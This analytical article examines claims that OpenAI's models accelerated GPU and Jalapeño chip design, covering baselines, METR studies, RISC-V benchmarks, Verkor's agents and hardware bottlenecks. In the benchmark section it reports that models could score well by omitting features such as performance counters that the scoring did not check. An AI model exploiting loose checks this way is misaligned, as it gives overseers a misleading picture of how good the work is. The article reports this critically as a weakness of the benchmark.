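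This example is a little unfair to the models, because engineers run out of easy gains too. Engineers and models also draw on the same supply of ideas. If many of the models' changes were already far down the AMD engineers' own lists, as Brockman said of OpenAI's experts, the engineers would have reached some of them next year. Next year's ordinary progress would then be smaller, because those changes would already have been made. The models would still have been useful, since AMD gets the savings in an earlier chip, but part of the extra year would be progress the engineers were going to make later anyway.

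Newer models could still keep the pace up by finding savings that the current ones miss.

### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI's other prominent claim about chip-design speed is that it developed Jalapeño in nine months. In June 2026 OpenAI said it believed this was the fastest development ever for a high-performance advanced chip of this kind, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also calls it a record. Shan and colleagues put the development time at about 16 months.

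Both figures are probably right, because they cover different periods. Shan and colleagues count from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that the nine months run from the initial RTL to tape-out, so they must have begun around February 2025. The nine months leave out most of the architecture work, since ServeTheHome's timeline puts the architecture concept in late 2024.

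The count could start even earlier. OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for more than 18 months when they announced their formal agreement on 13 October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot reported in early 2025 that Richard Ho, who leads the chip team, had joined OpenAI from Google more than a year earlier.

| Event taken as the start | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
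| Richard Ho joins OpenAI | before February 2024 | at least 21 |
| OpenAI and Broadcom begin working together | April 2024 or earlier | at least 19 |
| OpenAI begins hiring the design team | mid-2024 | about 16 |
| Architecture concept | late 2024 | about 12 |
| First RTL | about February 2025 | about 9 |

TechSpot, citing Reuters, said that a team of 40 would send the design to TSMC within months, but by OpenAI's count the team was only starting to write RTL at about that time. Perhaps the sources were too optimistic. Perhaps OpenAI dropped an earlier design and started again, in which case the team benefited from work that the nine months don't include. The sources also described a chip that could train models, while OpenAI designed Jalapeño only to run them, which makes a change of plan a bit more likely.

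The usual schedule is just as loosely defined. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years. AMD, on a page about its work with Synopsys, says companies have shortened design cycles for AI chips from 18–24 months to 12. Neither source specifies when the design period begins.

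Nine months is 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a schedule of 18 to 24 months, and 16 months is 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. Compared with a 12-month schedule, nine months is 1.3 times as fast, and 16 months is slower. A writer can therefore present the same chip as evidence of a dramatic speed-up or of none, depending on which two figures they compare. Most press coverage compared the nine months with schedules that may well include hiring and architecture.

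A firm that releases a chip every 12 months usually starts from its last one, with an experienced team in place, while OpenAI had neither. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, compares OpenAI's 16 months with the time other companies took on their first chips and finds it unusually fast, which seems the fairest of these comparisons. But Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses a lot of its own logic across customers' chips, so OpenAI did not have to design everything from scratch.

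The nine months end in November 2025, when the first version of Jalapeño, called A0, taped out. Shan and colleagues report that a revised version, B0, was already at the factory in August 2026, with roughly 25% better performance per watt than A0. The peak speed they report for B0 matches the one OpenAI gave for Jalapeño at Hot Chips, so OpenAI will probably deploy B0. A count that ended with the deployed version would be several months longer.

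Shan and colleagues reported in August that the models saved 8% of the area of Jalapeño's vector unit, but OpenAI's team estimated 13% in November. OpenAI may have counted the unit's whole area in August and only its standard cells in November, or compared the new circuits with a different earlier version each time. If so, the change of baseline alone raised the reported saving by more than half.

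### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers have argued for years over the baseline of an earlier AI result in chip design. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. They reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area, and that the same task could take engineers months.

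The size of this speed-up depends heavily on whether one counts calendar hours or working hours. Three months are about 2,200 calendar hours, or roughly 360 times six hours. An engineer who works 40 hours a week works about 520 hours in three months, which is about 87 times six hours.

Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, objected to both sides of the comparison. Google had not explained what the human time included, and engineers might have spent part of it waiting for other teams to change the design, or using poor software. AlphaChip's six hours left out its pre-training on 20 other blocks. Outsiders also couldn't examine the human layouts, because they were for Google's own TPU chips.

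The choice of software to compare against caused at least as much trouble. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt missing parts of Google's method and tested it on public circuits. They compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a 1980s method that makes random changes to a layout and becomes less likely over time to keep those that make it worse. Both generally did better than Google's method.

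*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's reply by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, said that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the system, had given it 26 processes for gathering experience where Google used 512, and had used half as many GPUs. It said the team had also stopped training too early and tested on older manufacturing processes. The reply noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. It also reported a blind test inside Google, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3, and beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Google did not name the tools because their licences forbid customers to publish such comparisons.

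The point about pre-training is fair, because a system that learns from experience should have some before a test. But the San Diego researchers replied that, according to the notes to Google's public code, results on one of the test circuits were comparable without pre-training. And if pre-training is essential, the comparison should include the resources it takes, at least until the company has used the pre-trained system on many chip designs.

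Google's strongest evidence is that it kept expanding its use of AlphaChip, which placed 10 blocks in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. On average, AlphaChip's layouts needed 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% less wire than those of Google's engineers. Google would be unlikely to use the tool more if it made the chips worse. But a modest reduction in wire doesn't confirm that AlphaChip does in hours what takes engineers months, and outsiders still can't check how good the engineers' layouts were.

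AMD's tape-out is the same kind of evidence, and it doesn't settle the question of the speed-up either. AMD's blocks are as secret as Google's, so no university can rerun the comparison. If licences for Synopsys's tools contain similar terms, even AMD may not be free to publish everything it knows about how those tools perform on their own.

OpenAI's comparison is stronger than Google's in one respect. Google compared machine layouts with human ones, and critics could say that the people had not tried hard enough. AMD had already optimised its designs heavily before anyone thought of testing a model on them, so the PPA baseline is hard to dismiss as weak. This does not support the claim about a year of progress, because no one has carried out that year of work for comparison.

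### How well engineers judge the time they save

If the year is an engineer's estimate, it matters how good such estimates are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied this question in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 software developers who knew their projects well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

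The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 with it, and the developers believed it had taken 80. They were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If whoever estimated AMD's year made an error of the same size, the true speed-up would be 1.6 instead of 2.4, which is still a real gain. This calculation only gives a sense of scale, since there is no particular reason to expect the same error in a different trade with far stronger models.

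METR's result doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are very old by the standards of late 2026. The gap between how long people felt the work took and how long it actually took may have lasted, since it depends partly on human memory. Waiting for a model and correcting its output may feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer.

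In August 2025 METR followed up with a smaller study, in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real software tasks. The agent's code passed the developers' automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge without more work, because of gaps in documentation, testing or code quality. Timing the work only until the tests passed would have left out these fixes. Circuit rewrites have better automatic checks than most software, so AMD probably had less of this extra work, though integrating a block into a GPU is not trivial.

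METR then tried to repeat the original trial with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first study now finished about 18% faster when they could use AI, and the new recruits finished about 4% faster. The margin of error in both groups was wide enough to include no effect.

METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed away from the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The tasks that would have shown the largest savings were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, and that it would have to redesign its experiment to measure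 by how much.

Chip companies will have the same difficulty. AMD's engineers used AI before this project, so an ordinary year of work there already includes some AI, and future years will include more. A company that wants to measure how much the latest models add should compare them with its engineers' current tools soon, before those tools include the same models.

### Data that would make the claim checkable

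The before-and-after figures for every block would show how much the models improved AMD's designs. To check the year, outsiders would also need to know:

- how much AMD improved the same blocks in each of the last three or four years, with the manufacturing process held constant and the same PPA formula
- who estimated the year, whether they did so before or after seeing the results, and whether they meant calendar time or labour
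- the events that started and ended the five months
- the engineer-months that each company spent, including set-up, checking and integration
- the cost of the models' computing and of the tool licences, next to AMD's usual spending on the same kind of work
- the changes that AMD's engineers made to those blocks during the same five months without the models

AMD could publish much of this without revealing any circuits, by labeling the blocks A to J and giving each year's gain as a percentage. The past gains on these blocks matter most. If they had averaged 3% a year and the models achieved 3% in five months, the claim would hold on its most natural reading. If they had averaged 8% a year, the models' 3% would be about what AMD's engineers achieve in five months.

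A trial like METR's would be better still, because past gains may not predict what engineers would have done this year. AMD could choose 20 blocks and randomly assign ten to engineers with OpenAI's models and ten to engineers with their usual tools. Both groups would have five months and the same number of people.

Suppose engineers normally gain 6% a year, or 2.5% in five months, and the models deliver 6% in five months. If gains on individual blocks have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of 1.8 points. The expected difference of 3.5 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 40 blocks in each group, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the difference would be clear. AMD would have to choose the list of blocks before the draw and report results for all of them, including any that the models did not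 improve.

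## What tests on small open processors show

Along with the AMD results, OpenAI published a benchmark of 9,881 scored runs in which five of its models worked on two small processors. Both processors are public, so other researchers could set up a similar test, which they can't do for AMD's circuits.

The processors are PicoRV32 and Ibex, two open 32-bit RISC-V cores. A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions. According to 日本時事新聞, PicoRV32 is a small core for FPGAs, and OpenTitan, an open project for security chips, uses Ibex.

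OpenAI set two tasks. In one, a model received a core's RTL and had to rewrite it to make the core carry out more instructions per second. In the other, it received only written requirements and a template showing how the core connects to its surroundings, and had to decide how data would move through the core and how many pipeline stages to use. A pipelined core splits each instruction into steps and works on several instructions at once, each at a different step.

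### How OpenAI scored a design

A simulation first checked whether the design produced the right outputs. Designs that failed this check or took up more than 16 times the original core's area scored zero. For the others, OpenAI measured how many instructions the core completed per clock cycle on programs the models had not seen, so that they could not tune their designs to those programs. It multiplied the geometric mean of these results by the core's estimated maximum clock frequency. 雷峰网 reports that this estimate came from Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. OpenAI then divided the product by the best result observed, so the best run scored 1.0.

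Suppose a core completes 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 instructions per cycle on three programs and can run at 200 MHz. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0, about 0.737. Multiplying that by 200 MHz gives about 147 million instructions per second. If the best result is 210 million, the score is 147 / 210, or 0.70.

A model can trade one factor for the other. If it splits the same core's pipeline into more, shorter stages, the clock might rise to 300 MHz. But a longer pipeline loses more cycles whenever the core starts on the wrong instructions, so the mean might fall to 0.6 instructions per cycle. The core would then complete 180 million instructions per second and score 0.86.

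OpenAI counted failed designs as zeros when it averaged each model's scores, so the average combines how often a model's designs work with how fast the working ones are. Suppose two models both score 0.8 whenever their designs work, but one succeeds in 40% of runs and the other in 80%. The second model's average would be twice as high, at 0.64 compared with 0.32, although its working designs are no faster.

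That difference might not matter much to a chip company. If the company ran the weaker model five times on the same task, it would have a 92% chance of getting at least one working design, assuming the runs were independent. It could discard the failures automatically and lose only some computing time. It would gain more from a model that found a faster design than from one that failed less often.

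### The results at 112,000 tokens

OpenAI tested several token budgets. 凤凰网科技 reports that at about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores when improving existing RTL. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT-6.1 Sol also beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores.

All five models scored higher on both cores when they designed from a specification. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged just over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. No run can score more than 1.0, so at most about a quarter of its Ibex runs can have scored zero.

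GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on PicoRV32 when it improved existing RTL than when it started from a specification, so its average on the first task was probably below about 0.75. The older model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about half as much, which would put it below 0.4.

A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 is unlikely to be luck. If OpenAI divided its runs evenly among the 20 combinations of five models, two tasks and two cores, each combination had about 494 runs. If it also used five token budgets, each average would come from about 100 runs. With a standard deviation of 0.35 between runs, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the rise would be six times that.

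All these runs used the same two cores, though. More runs on these cores would make the averages more precise, but wouldn't show how the models do on a cache controller or a matrix multiplier.

### Why models did better from a specification

Models do better when they start from a specification than when they start from a working design. 雷峰网 explains that a model rewriting a core has to work with how the old design stores its state, executes instructions and controls each step. A model that starts from a specification can plan the whole pipeline from scratch, and it doesn't have to use part of its token budget to read the old code.

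PicoRV32 probably makes this advantage larger. Its designer wanted a small core, and it averages about four clock cycles per instruction. A simple pipelined core completes close to one instruction per cycle, so a model can gain a lot of speed by replacing PicoRV32's structure with a textbook pipeline. Doing this by editing the old RTL is harder, because the model has to change nearly everything while keeping the core working.

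OpenAI also gave a less flattering explanation, which it said may account for part of the difference in scores. A model working from the specification could leave out features of the original core, such as performance counters (registers that count events like completed instructions) and some extra instructions. These features add little speed on the test programs, and leaving them out simplifies the design.

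The area limit is also very loose. A core twice as fast as the original but with ten times the area would pass and score well. On a GPU, that area could hold ten copies of the original core, which together could do up to ten times the work if the task could be split evenly among them. AMD's engineers would reject this trade for any block repeated many times on the chip.

The clock frequency is also a pre-layout estimate, which probably overstates the speed of large designs most, since their signals tend to travel further. OpenAI said a test closer to production work would require the missing features, set a tighter area limit and check timing after layout.

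### What the trend means for the AMD claim

The benchmark is good evidence that OpenAI's newer models are better at RTL than its older ones. Each comparison used the same cores, the same checks and about the same number of tokens, so the newer models' better results didn't come just from using more tokens. If the improvement carries over to industrial circuits, it makes further savings on AMD's blocks more likely. It isn't clear which models OpenAI used at AMD, and over nearly five months it may have used several.

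But we can't tell from the benchmark how much time the models saved AMD. It compares models with the best run, not with engineers, and it doesn't measure how long a person would have needed for the same improvement.

| | OpenAI's benchmark | AMD project |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | More instructions per second | Better power, performance and area |
| Starting point | Two small public cores, or a specification | Secret blocks that engineers had tuned for years |
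| Area | Free up to 16 times the original | Part of the result |
| Behaviour check | Simulation | Synopsys tools, methods not published |
| Compared with | The best run observed | AMD's earlier design, and about a year of ordinary progress |

The scale also makes future progress hard to see. GPT-6.2 Astra's successors can't double its score of 0.75 on Ibex, however good they are. If a later model produces a core twice as fast as today's best and OpenAI recalculates the scores, that 0.75 will fall to about 0.38. OpenAI could avoid this problem by publishing the instructions per second, failure rate and area for each model.

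The models may well have also seen these processors in training, because the code for PicoRV32, Ibex and many faster RISC-V cores is freely available online. Memorization can't easily explain the AMD result, because AMD doesn't publish the RTL of its GPUs. The AMD work is a harder test in this respect, though outsiders know much less about it.

### A processor from 219 words

Other groups have had AI agents design RISC-V processors. Verkor, a company that builds AI agents for chip design, reported one of the best-known cases in March 2026. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete processor layout in 12 hours without human help.

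The document was short but left fewer decisions open than OpenAI's specification task. It required a five-stage pipeline that starts one instruction at a time, in order, and set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a target of 1.6 GHz. The agent had access to RISC-V manuals, design tools and Spike, a RISC-V simulator that served as the reference for correct behaviour.

The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then built and tested each module separately before running whole programs on the processor and comparing the results with Spike's. In one test, the processor stored the third value in the wrong register. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and executed it instead of discarding it.

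Once the test programs passed, the agent used timing reports to improve the RTL. It took several versions through layout and compared them. Some lost two cycles whenever the program took a branch (a jump to another part of the program), and others lost one. The agent found that the one-cycle version was workable, even though it put more logic on the slowest path.

The finished processor ran at 1.48 GHz according to the design tools, 7.5% short of the target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, or about 2.2 per megahertz, which is well under half of what Itoh and Kadomoto measured for their more complex processor.

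Verkor's test went further than OpenAI's because the speed came from a finished layout with wires in place. But the agent used ASAP7, a set of design files that imitates a 7-nanometre process for research. No factory runs that process, so nobody can manufacture the layout as it stands. The agent also checked the processor only in simulation.

Krishna and colleagues report that the agent sometimes reasoned about RTL as if it were ordinary software that runs line by line. It once concluded that having fewer lines that depend on each other would give a shorter path in the chip, which doesn't follow, because a single line can describe a whole multiplier. Another time, it missed its timing target and began rebuilding the pipeline with more stages before looking for a simpler cause. The agent eventually corrected such mistakes using timing reports, but this took extra tokens.

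The results also depended on the wording of the requirements. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches. Similarly, models in OpenAI's specification task could drop performance counters because the scoring didn't require them.

Verkor predicts that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. One small processor is weak evidence for that. According to the paper, the agent also fixed functional and timing faults in a much larger out-of-order processor, but needed experienced architects to get good results on designs of that complexity.

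### Larger designs two months later

Verkor's next paper gives a better idea of how quickly this ability is growing. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, date the first processor to about December 2025. Their new version used models released in April 2026 and a redesigned set of cooperating agents, and they report that it can handle tasks 80 times as large. Because both the models and the software around them changed, the gain can't be credited to the models alone. OpenAI's benchmark compares models on fixed tasks, so it better separates the models' contribution from other changes.

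The largest design was VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data a language model keeps about text it has already processed. The agents worked for about 80 hours and produced a design with 5,129 floating-point units, which they fitted to an FPGA at 125 MHz.

Some people in the industry had told Verkor that its first processor was an easier task because models had probably been trained on open RISC-V cores. Verkor calls this objection "specious". Its stronger reply is VerTQ, because Google had announced TurboQuant only in March 2026 and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it. A model could still have drawn on public designs for the individual parts, as human engineers do.

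The agents tested VerTQ by simulating all 36 layers of a small Qwen language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens because they had too few servers for more. The user had also told them to leave out all error handling. Leaving it out makes a design simpler but, like the missing counters in OpenAI's benchmark, would often be unacceptable in a product.

The agents also designed an adder for 32-bit floating-point numbers that reached 896 MHz on an FPGA. Krishna and colleagues report that it has a faster clock than the FPGA maker's own adder and a similar number of pipeline stages, but uses slightly more logic. Partway through the work, a person raised the target from 500 to 800 MHz.

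The agents tested the adder on 918,000 pairs of numbers, roughly one in 20 trillion of the about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible pairs of 32-bit inputs. The tests included the special cases that most often break such circuits, which makes them better than a random sample of that size, but a chip company would still want a proof that the adder works for every pair.

In a fourth project, the agents added a feature to an existing open-source network switch. Krishna and colleagues say they had to give the agents considerably more detailed instructions than they normally do for new designs. This fits OpenAI's finding that its models did better when they could start from scratch. AMD's project was the harder kind, because its models had to work within existing designs.

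### Independent tests of RTL rewriting

The closest academic counterparts to the AMD work are benchmarks in which a model receives an existing circuit and has to improve its power, performance or area. Few exist so far. *POET* (2026), which presents a method for saving power, says dedicated datasets for this task have only recently appeared. It describes RTL-OPT, a set of 40 expert-written circuits, as one of the larger ones. Another dataset, PfP, pairs ordinary modules with low-power versions made by hand, but all its modules are small.

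The expert versions in PfP let us compare a model's work with a person's. If an expert reduced a module's power by 20% and a model reduces it by 15% from the same starting point, the model has achieved three-quarters of the expert's saving. OpenAI's benchmark doesn't allow this comparison because its scores are relative to the best machine-made design.

In November 2026, *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* compared several methods on 16 designs. RTLScout and Dr. RTL change only the RTL, Self-Evolved ABC changes only the synthesis software, and the paper's own method changes both. Every method used the same DeepSeek model by default and had ten rounds to improve each design, and a commercial tool then measured the resulting circuits. The test therefore compares ways of using a model, while OpenAI's test compares different models.

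A large percentage improvement in the paper's timing figures can mean a very small gain in speed. The figures measure slack, the spare time on a signal path, which is negative when the signal arrives late. Suppose the signal on the slowest path in a 500-picosecond cycle arrives 10 picoseconds late, and a rewrite reduces that to 5. The paper's formula gives a 50% improvement in slack, but the shortest cycle at which the circuit works has fallen only from 510 to 505 picoseconds, about 1%.

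The score that guides the search gives timing 70% of the weight, and area and power 15% each. For a block that already meets its clock target, AMD would probably want area and power to get most of the weight. *POET* makes a similar criticism of earlier methods, that weighted sums can't express a preference for low power unless somebody adjusts the weights by hand.

These benchmarks make it easier to believe that models can improve RTL, because researchers with no stake in AMD or OpenAI have tested the same kind of work. They provide little evidence of how large the gains should be on a mature GPU, because their circuits are mostly small and nobody has tuned them through several generations of products. The average gain of 1.77% in *CktEvo* is consistent with a single block improving by 14%, but it would be surprising if most of AMD's blocks had improved that much.

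## What faster design could do for AI hardware

If models save a chip company several months of design work, the company can keep its launch date and use the time to improve the chip, or launch the same chip sooner. AMD seems to have taken the first option. OpenAI says AI helped the Jalapeño team do some of both, reaching tape-out sooner and fitting more computing performance into the chip.

The value of a better chip depends on how much of the chip the models can improve, and how much sooner it can launch depends on all the other work needed to get it into a data centre.

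### How much sooner a chip could arrive

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the time that the part takes up, and s is how many times faster it becomes.

Suppose a chip takes 24 months from the first plans to the data centre, and writing and optimising the RTL takes 6 of them. If models make that stage 2.4 times as fast, the ratio implied by OpenAI's claim about AMD, it takes 2.5 months. The whole programme then takes 20.5 months, a speed-up of 1.17. If the models completed that stage instantly, the programme would still take 18 months, a speed-up of 1.33.

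The result improves if models speed up other stages too. The next table divides the same invented programme into 2 months of architecture, 6 of RTL, 6 of verification and layout, and 10 of manufacture and testing.

| Work that models speed up | Programme length if that work is 2.4 times as fast | Speed-up | Speed-up if that work is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | 20.5 months | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| RTL, verification and layout | 17 months | 1.41 | 2.0 |
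| All design work | 15.8 months | 1.52 | 2.4 |

Verification and layout therefore matter as much as RTL in this example, which is one reason Synopsys and OpenAI want GPT-Synopsys to handle both. The last row shows that even if all design work took no time, the whole programme would be only 2.4 times as fast.

The table treats the stages as sequential, but in practice they overlap, so a faster stage may save less time than the formula predicts. If engineers need five months to build the tests for a block while others spend six months on its RTL, cutting the RTL work to 2.5 months would finish the block only one month sooner.

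### The stages that remain

There are few public figures for individual stages. Futurum Group writes that architecture, RTL, verification, timing closure, layout and packaging qualification (tests of how the chip is joined to its memory and other parts) each take "quarters". It considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a leading AI chip. If each of the six stages took two quarters and none overlapped, they would take 36 months, so fast teams must overlap much of the work. Merritt writes in *Silicon Volley*, an article on Nvidia's blog, that several engineering teams work together for up to two years on one of the company's GPUs.

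The best dates for the stages after tape-out come from Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues reported on 25 August 2026 that OpenAI had taped out the chip in November 2025 and had been testing manufactured chips for three months. Manufacturing and packaging therefore took about six months.

| Stage of Jalapeño | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out | February to November 2025 | 9 months |
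| Manufacture and packaging | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Bring-up and qualification before first use | May to December 2026 (planned end) | 7 months |
| Increase to volume production | during 2027 (planned) | 12 months |

Shan and colleagues say most of the output is due at the end of 2027. The nine months OpenAI advertises are therefore about two-fifths of the time from first RTL to first use, and about a quarter of the time from first RTL to large numbers of chips.

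*'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut typical development times in half. If this means that going from RTL to tape-out would otherwise have taken 18 months, first use would have come after 31 months instead of 22, a 1.4-fold speed-up. Most of the output would have come after about 43 months instead of 34, a speed-up of less than 1.3-fold. Nine months is still a large saving for a company that is short of chips, though not all of it is due to AI.

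Nvidia's latest GPU, Rubin, went through the later stages somewhat faster. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of its packaged design to October 2025, and complete systems began reaching customers ten months later. Nvidia has decades of practice and more influence over its suppliers than almost any other company, so a newcomer is unlikely to do much better soon.

A model can't speed up wafer fabrication, because each layer of the circuit takes a series of physical steps. Bring-up is easier to shorten because much of it is software work that can start early. AMD did some of this work on its emulators. Engineers could save an emulator's state and return to it later instead of repeating a long run each time they looked for a fault, which Synopsys says helped speed up bring-up. OpenAI wrote its own simulator of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues report that the simulator predicts the chip's performance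 to within 5% of the measured value.

Better verification might save more time than any of this, because a serious fault can force another manufacturing run. Suppose that run takes six months, and AI models reduce the chance of needing it from 40% to 20%. The average saving would be 1.2 months per chip, but companies that avoid the extra run would save all six.

### Compared with the yearly trend

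AI chips were improving quickly before language models had any part in designing them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, gives two inconsistent rates for energy efficiency. It puts the gain at roughly 40% a year but also says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which would be a gain of only 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the higher rate. The overview's example falls between the two rates, at 32% a year, because Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020.

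In the earlier example based on the AMD result, a 14% power saving in a block that uses a fifth of the GPU die's power cut the whole module's power by about 2%. On this trend, chips gain 2% in about three weeks at 40% a year, or about four weeks at 29%. If the whole module did 14% more work per watt, which OpenAI has not claimed, the gain would equal five to six months of the trend. Either way, a year of circuit-design progress improves chips far less than they improve overall in a year.

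An earlier launch could be worth more. If the hypothetical 24-month programme finishes 3.5 months early, its customers get a chip about 10% more efficient than the trend would have given them at that point. If every later generation also took 20.5 months and brought the same gain as before, efficiency would improve by 48% a year instead of 40%.

That second assumption is probably too generous, because the gains come partly from better manufacturing. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the growth in speed to more transistors and other manufacturing improvements, and to circuits specialised for AI. Number formats designed for AI increased speed further. A company that finishes its design early still can't use a new manufacturing process until the factory is ready. It could release chips more often on the old process,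 but each would bring a smaller gain.

Companies also develop several generations at once. OpenAI is already working on the next two generations of Jalapeño, although the first isn't in use yet. A company that releases a chip every year and takes two years to develop each one has two in progress at a time. If development gets shorter, the company may keep releasing a chip every year but start each one later. Architects could then choose the memory size and number formats when they know more about the models the chip will run.

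Gains in performance per dollar reach buyers when factories produce a new generation of chips in large numbers, which may be more than a year after tape-out. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, but its *Trends in AI* notes that the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending.

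AI chips have become faster by using fewer bits for each number, but this source of gains is almost used up. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The three halvings from 32 to 4 are worth a factor of about eight. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower, so savings inside circuits may make up a larger share of future progress than they did in the past.

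### Memory, packaging and power

Most of the money in an AI chip goes on parts that a circuit rewrite doesn't touch. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates how companies divided their component spending at the end of 2025, averaged over chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Component | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor | 63% |
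| Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory | 15% |
| Logic dies, which do the calculating | about 13% |
| Other components | 9% |

Logic dies account for 13% of the component cost. If a rewrite makes the logic die 2.8% smaller, as in the earlier example, and the die's cost falls in proportion, the components become less than 0.4% cheaper. Rewrites are worth more when designers use the freed area for extra computing units, as OpenAI did, but the memory then has to supply those units with data.

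Better multipliers often don't help a chip write answers faster. OpenAI explains that reading a prompt keeps a chip's computing units busy, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. Jalapeño reads up to 15.4 terabytes a second. If it has to read 100 gigabytes of a model's parameters for each step of an answer, the step takes at least 6.5 milliseconds, however good the multipliers are. The chip can serve many users with one reading of the parameters, which gives the multipliers more to do, but each user still waits at least 6.5 milliseconds per step.

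Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a sense of how much memory matters. Its index of what chips can do when running AI agents accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The better multipliers and adders that OpenAI has described mainly raise arithmetic capacity.

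Faster design also doesn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make most of it, and Epoch AI thinks HBM supply was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. If the year's supply is enough for a million GPUs, a faster design team can't raise that number unless each chip needs less memory. An architect could reduce that need, but that is a much bigger change than rewriting a multiplier.

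The tightest limit on AI computing capacity keeps changing. In an interview republished by Longport, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said it had moved from packaging to power, then to data centres, and was now returning to chip manufacturing. AMD, for example, has struggled to increase production of the MI455X for its Helios systems, an effort that Shan and colleagues described in July 2026 as "ramp hell". AMD had already finished designing that chip, so faster RTL work would not have helped.

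For power, however, even a small design gain is useful. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the electricity that new chips need grows by a factor of about 1.8. Companies need about two years to build a data centre of a gigawatt or more. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

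Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space. If so, any power it saves can run more chips. If GPU modules use two-thirds of the 6 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreement with AMD, cutting their power use by 2% would free 80 megawatts, enough for 80,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. OpenAI could run them without waiting for a new grid connection, though it would still have to buy them.

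Cheaper design could also lead more companies to design their own chips. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Google, Amazon and Microsoft already have their own AI chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking into designing one. Roach reports that others in the industry have been asking OpenAI how it shortened its schedule. More chips suited to particular kinds of work would probably raise efficiency, but their designers would mostly compete for the same TSMC factories and HBM.

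### What Jalapeño shows about the whole system

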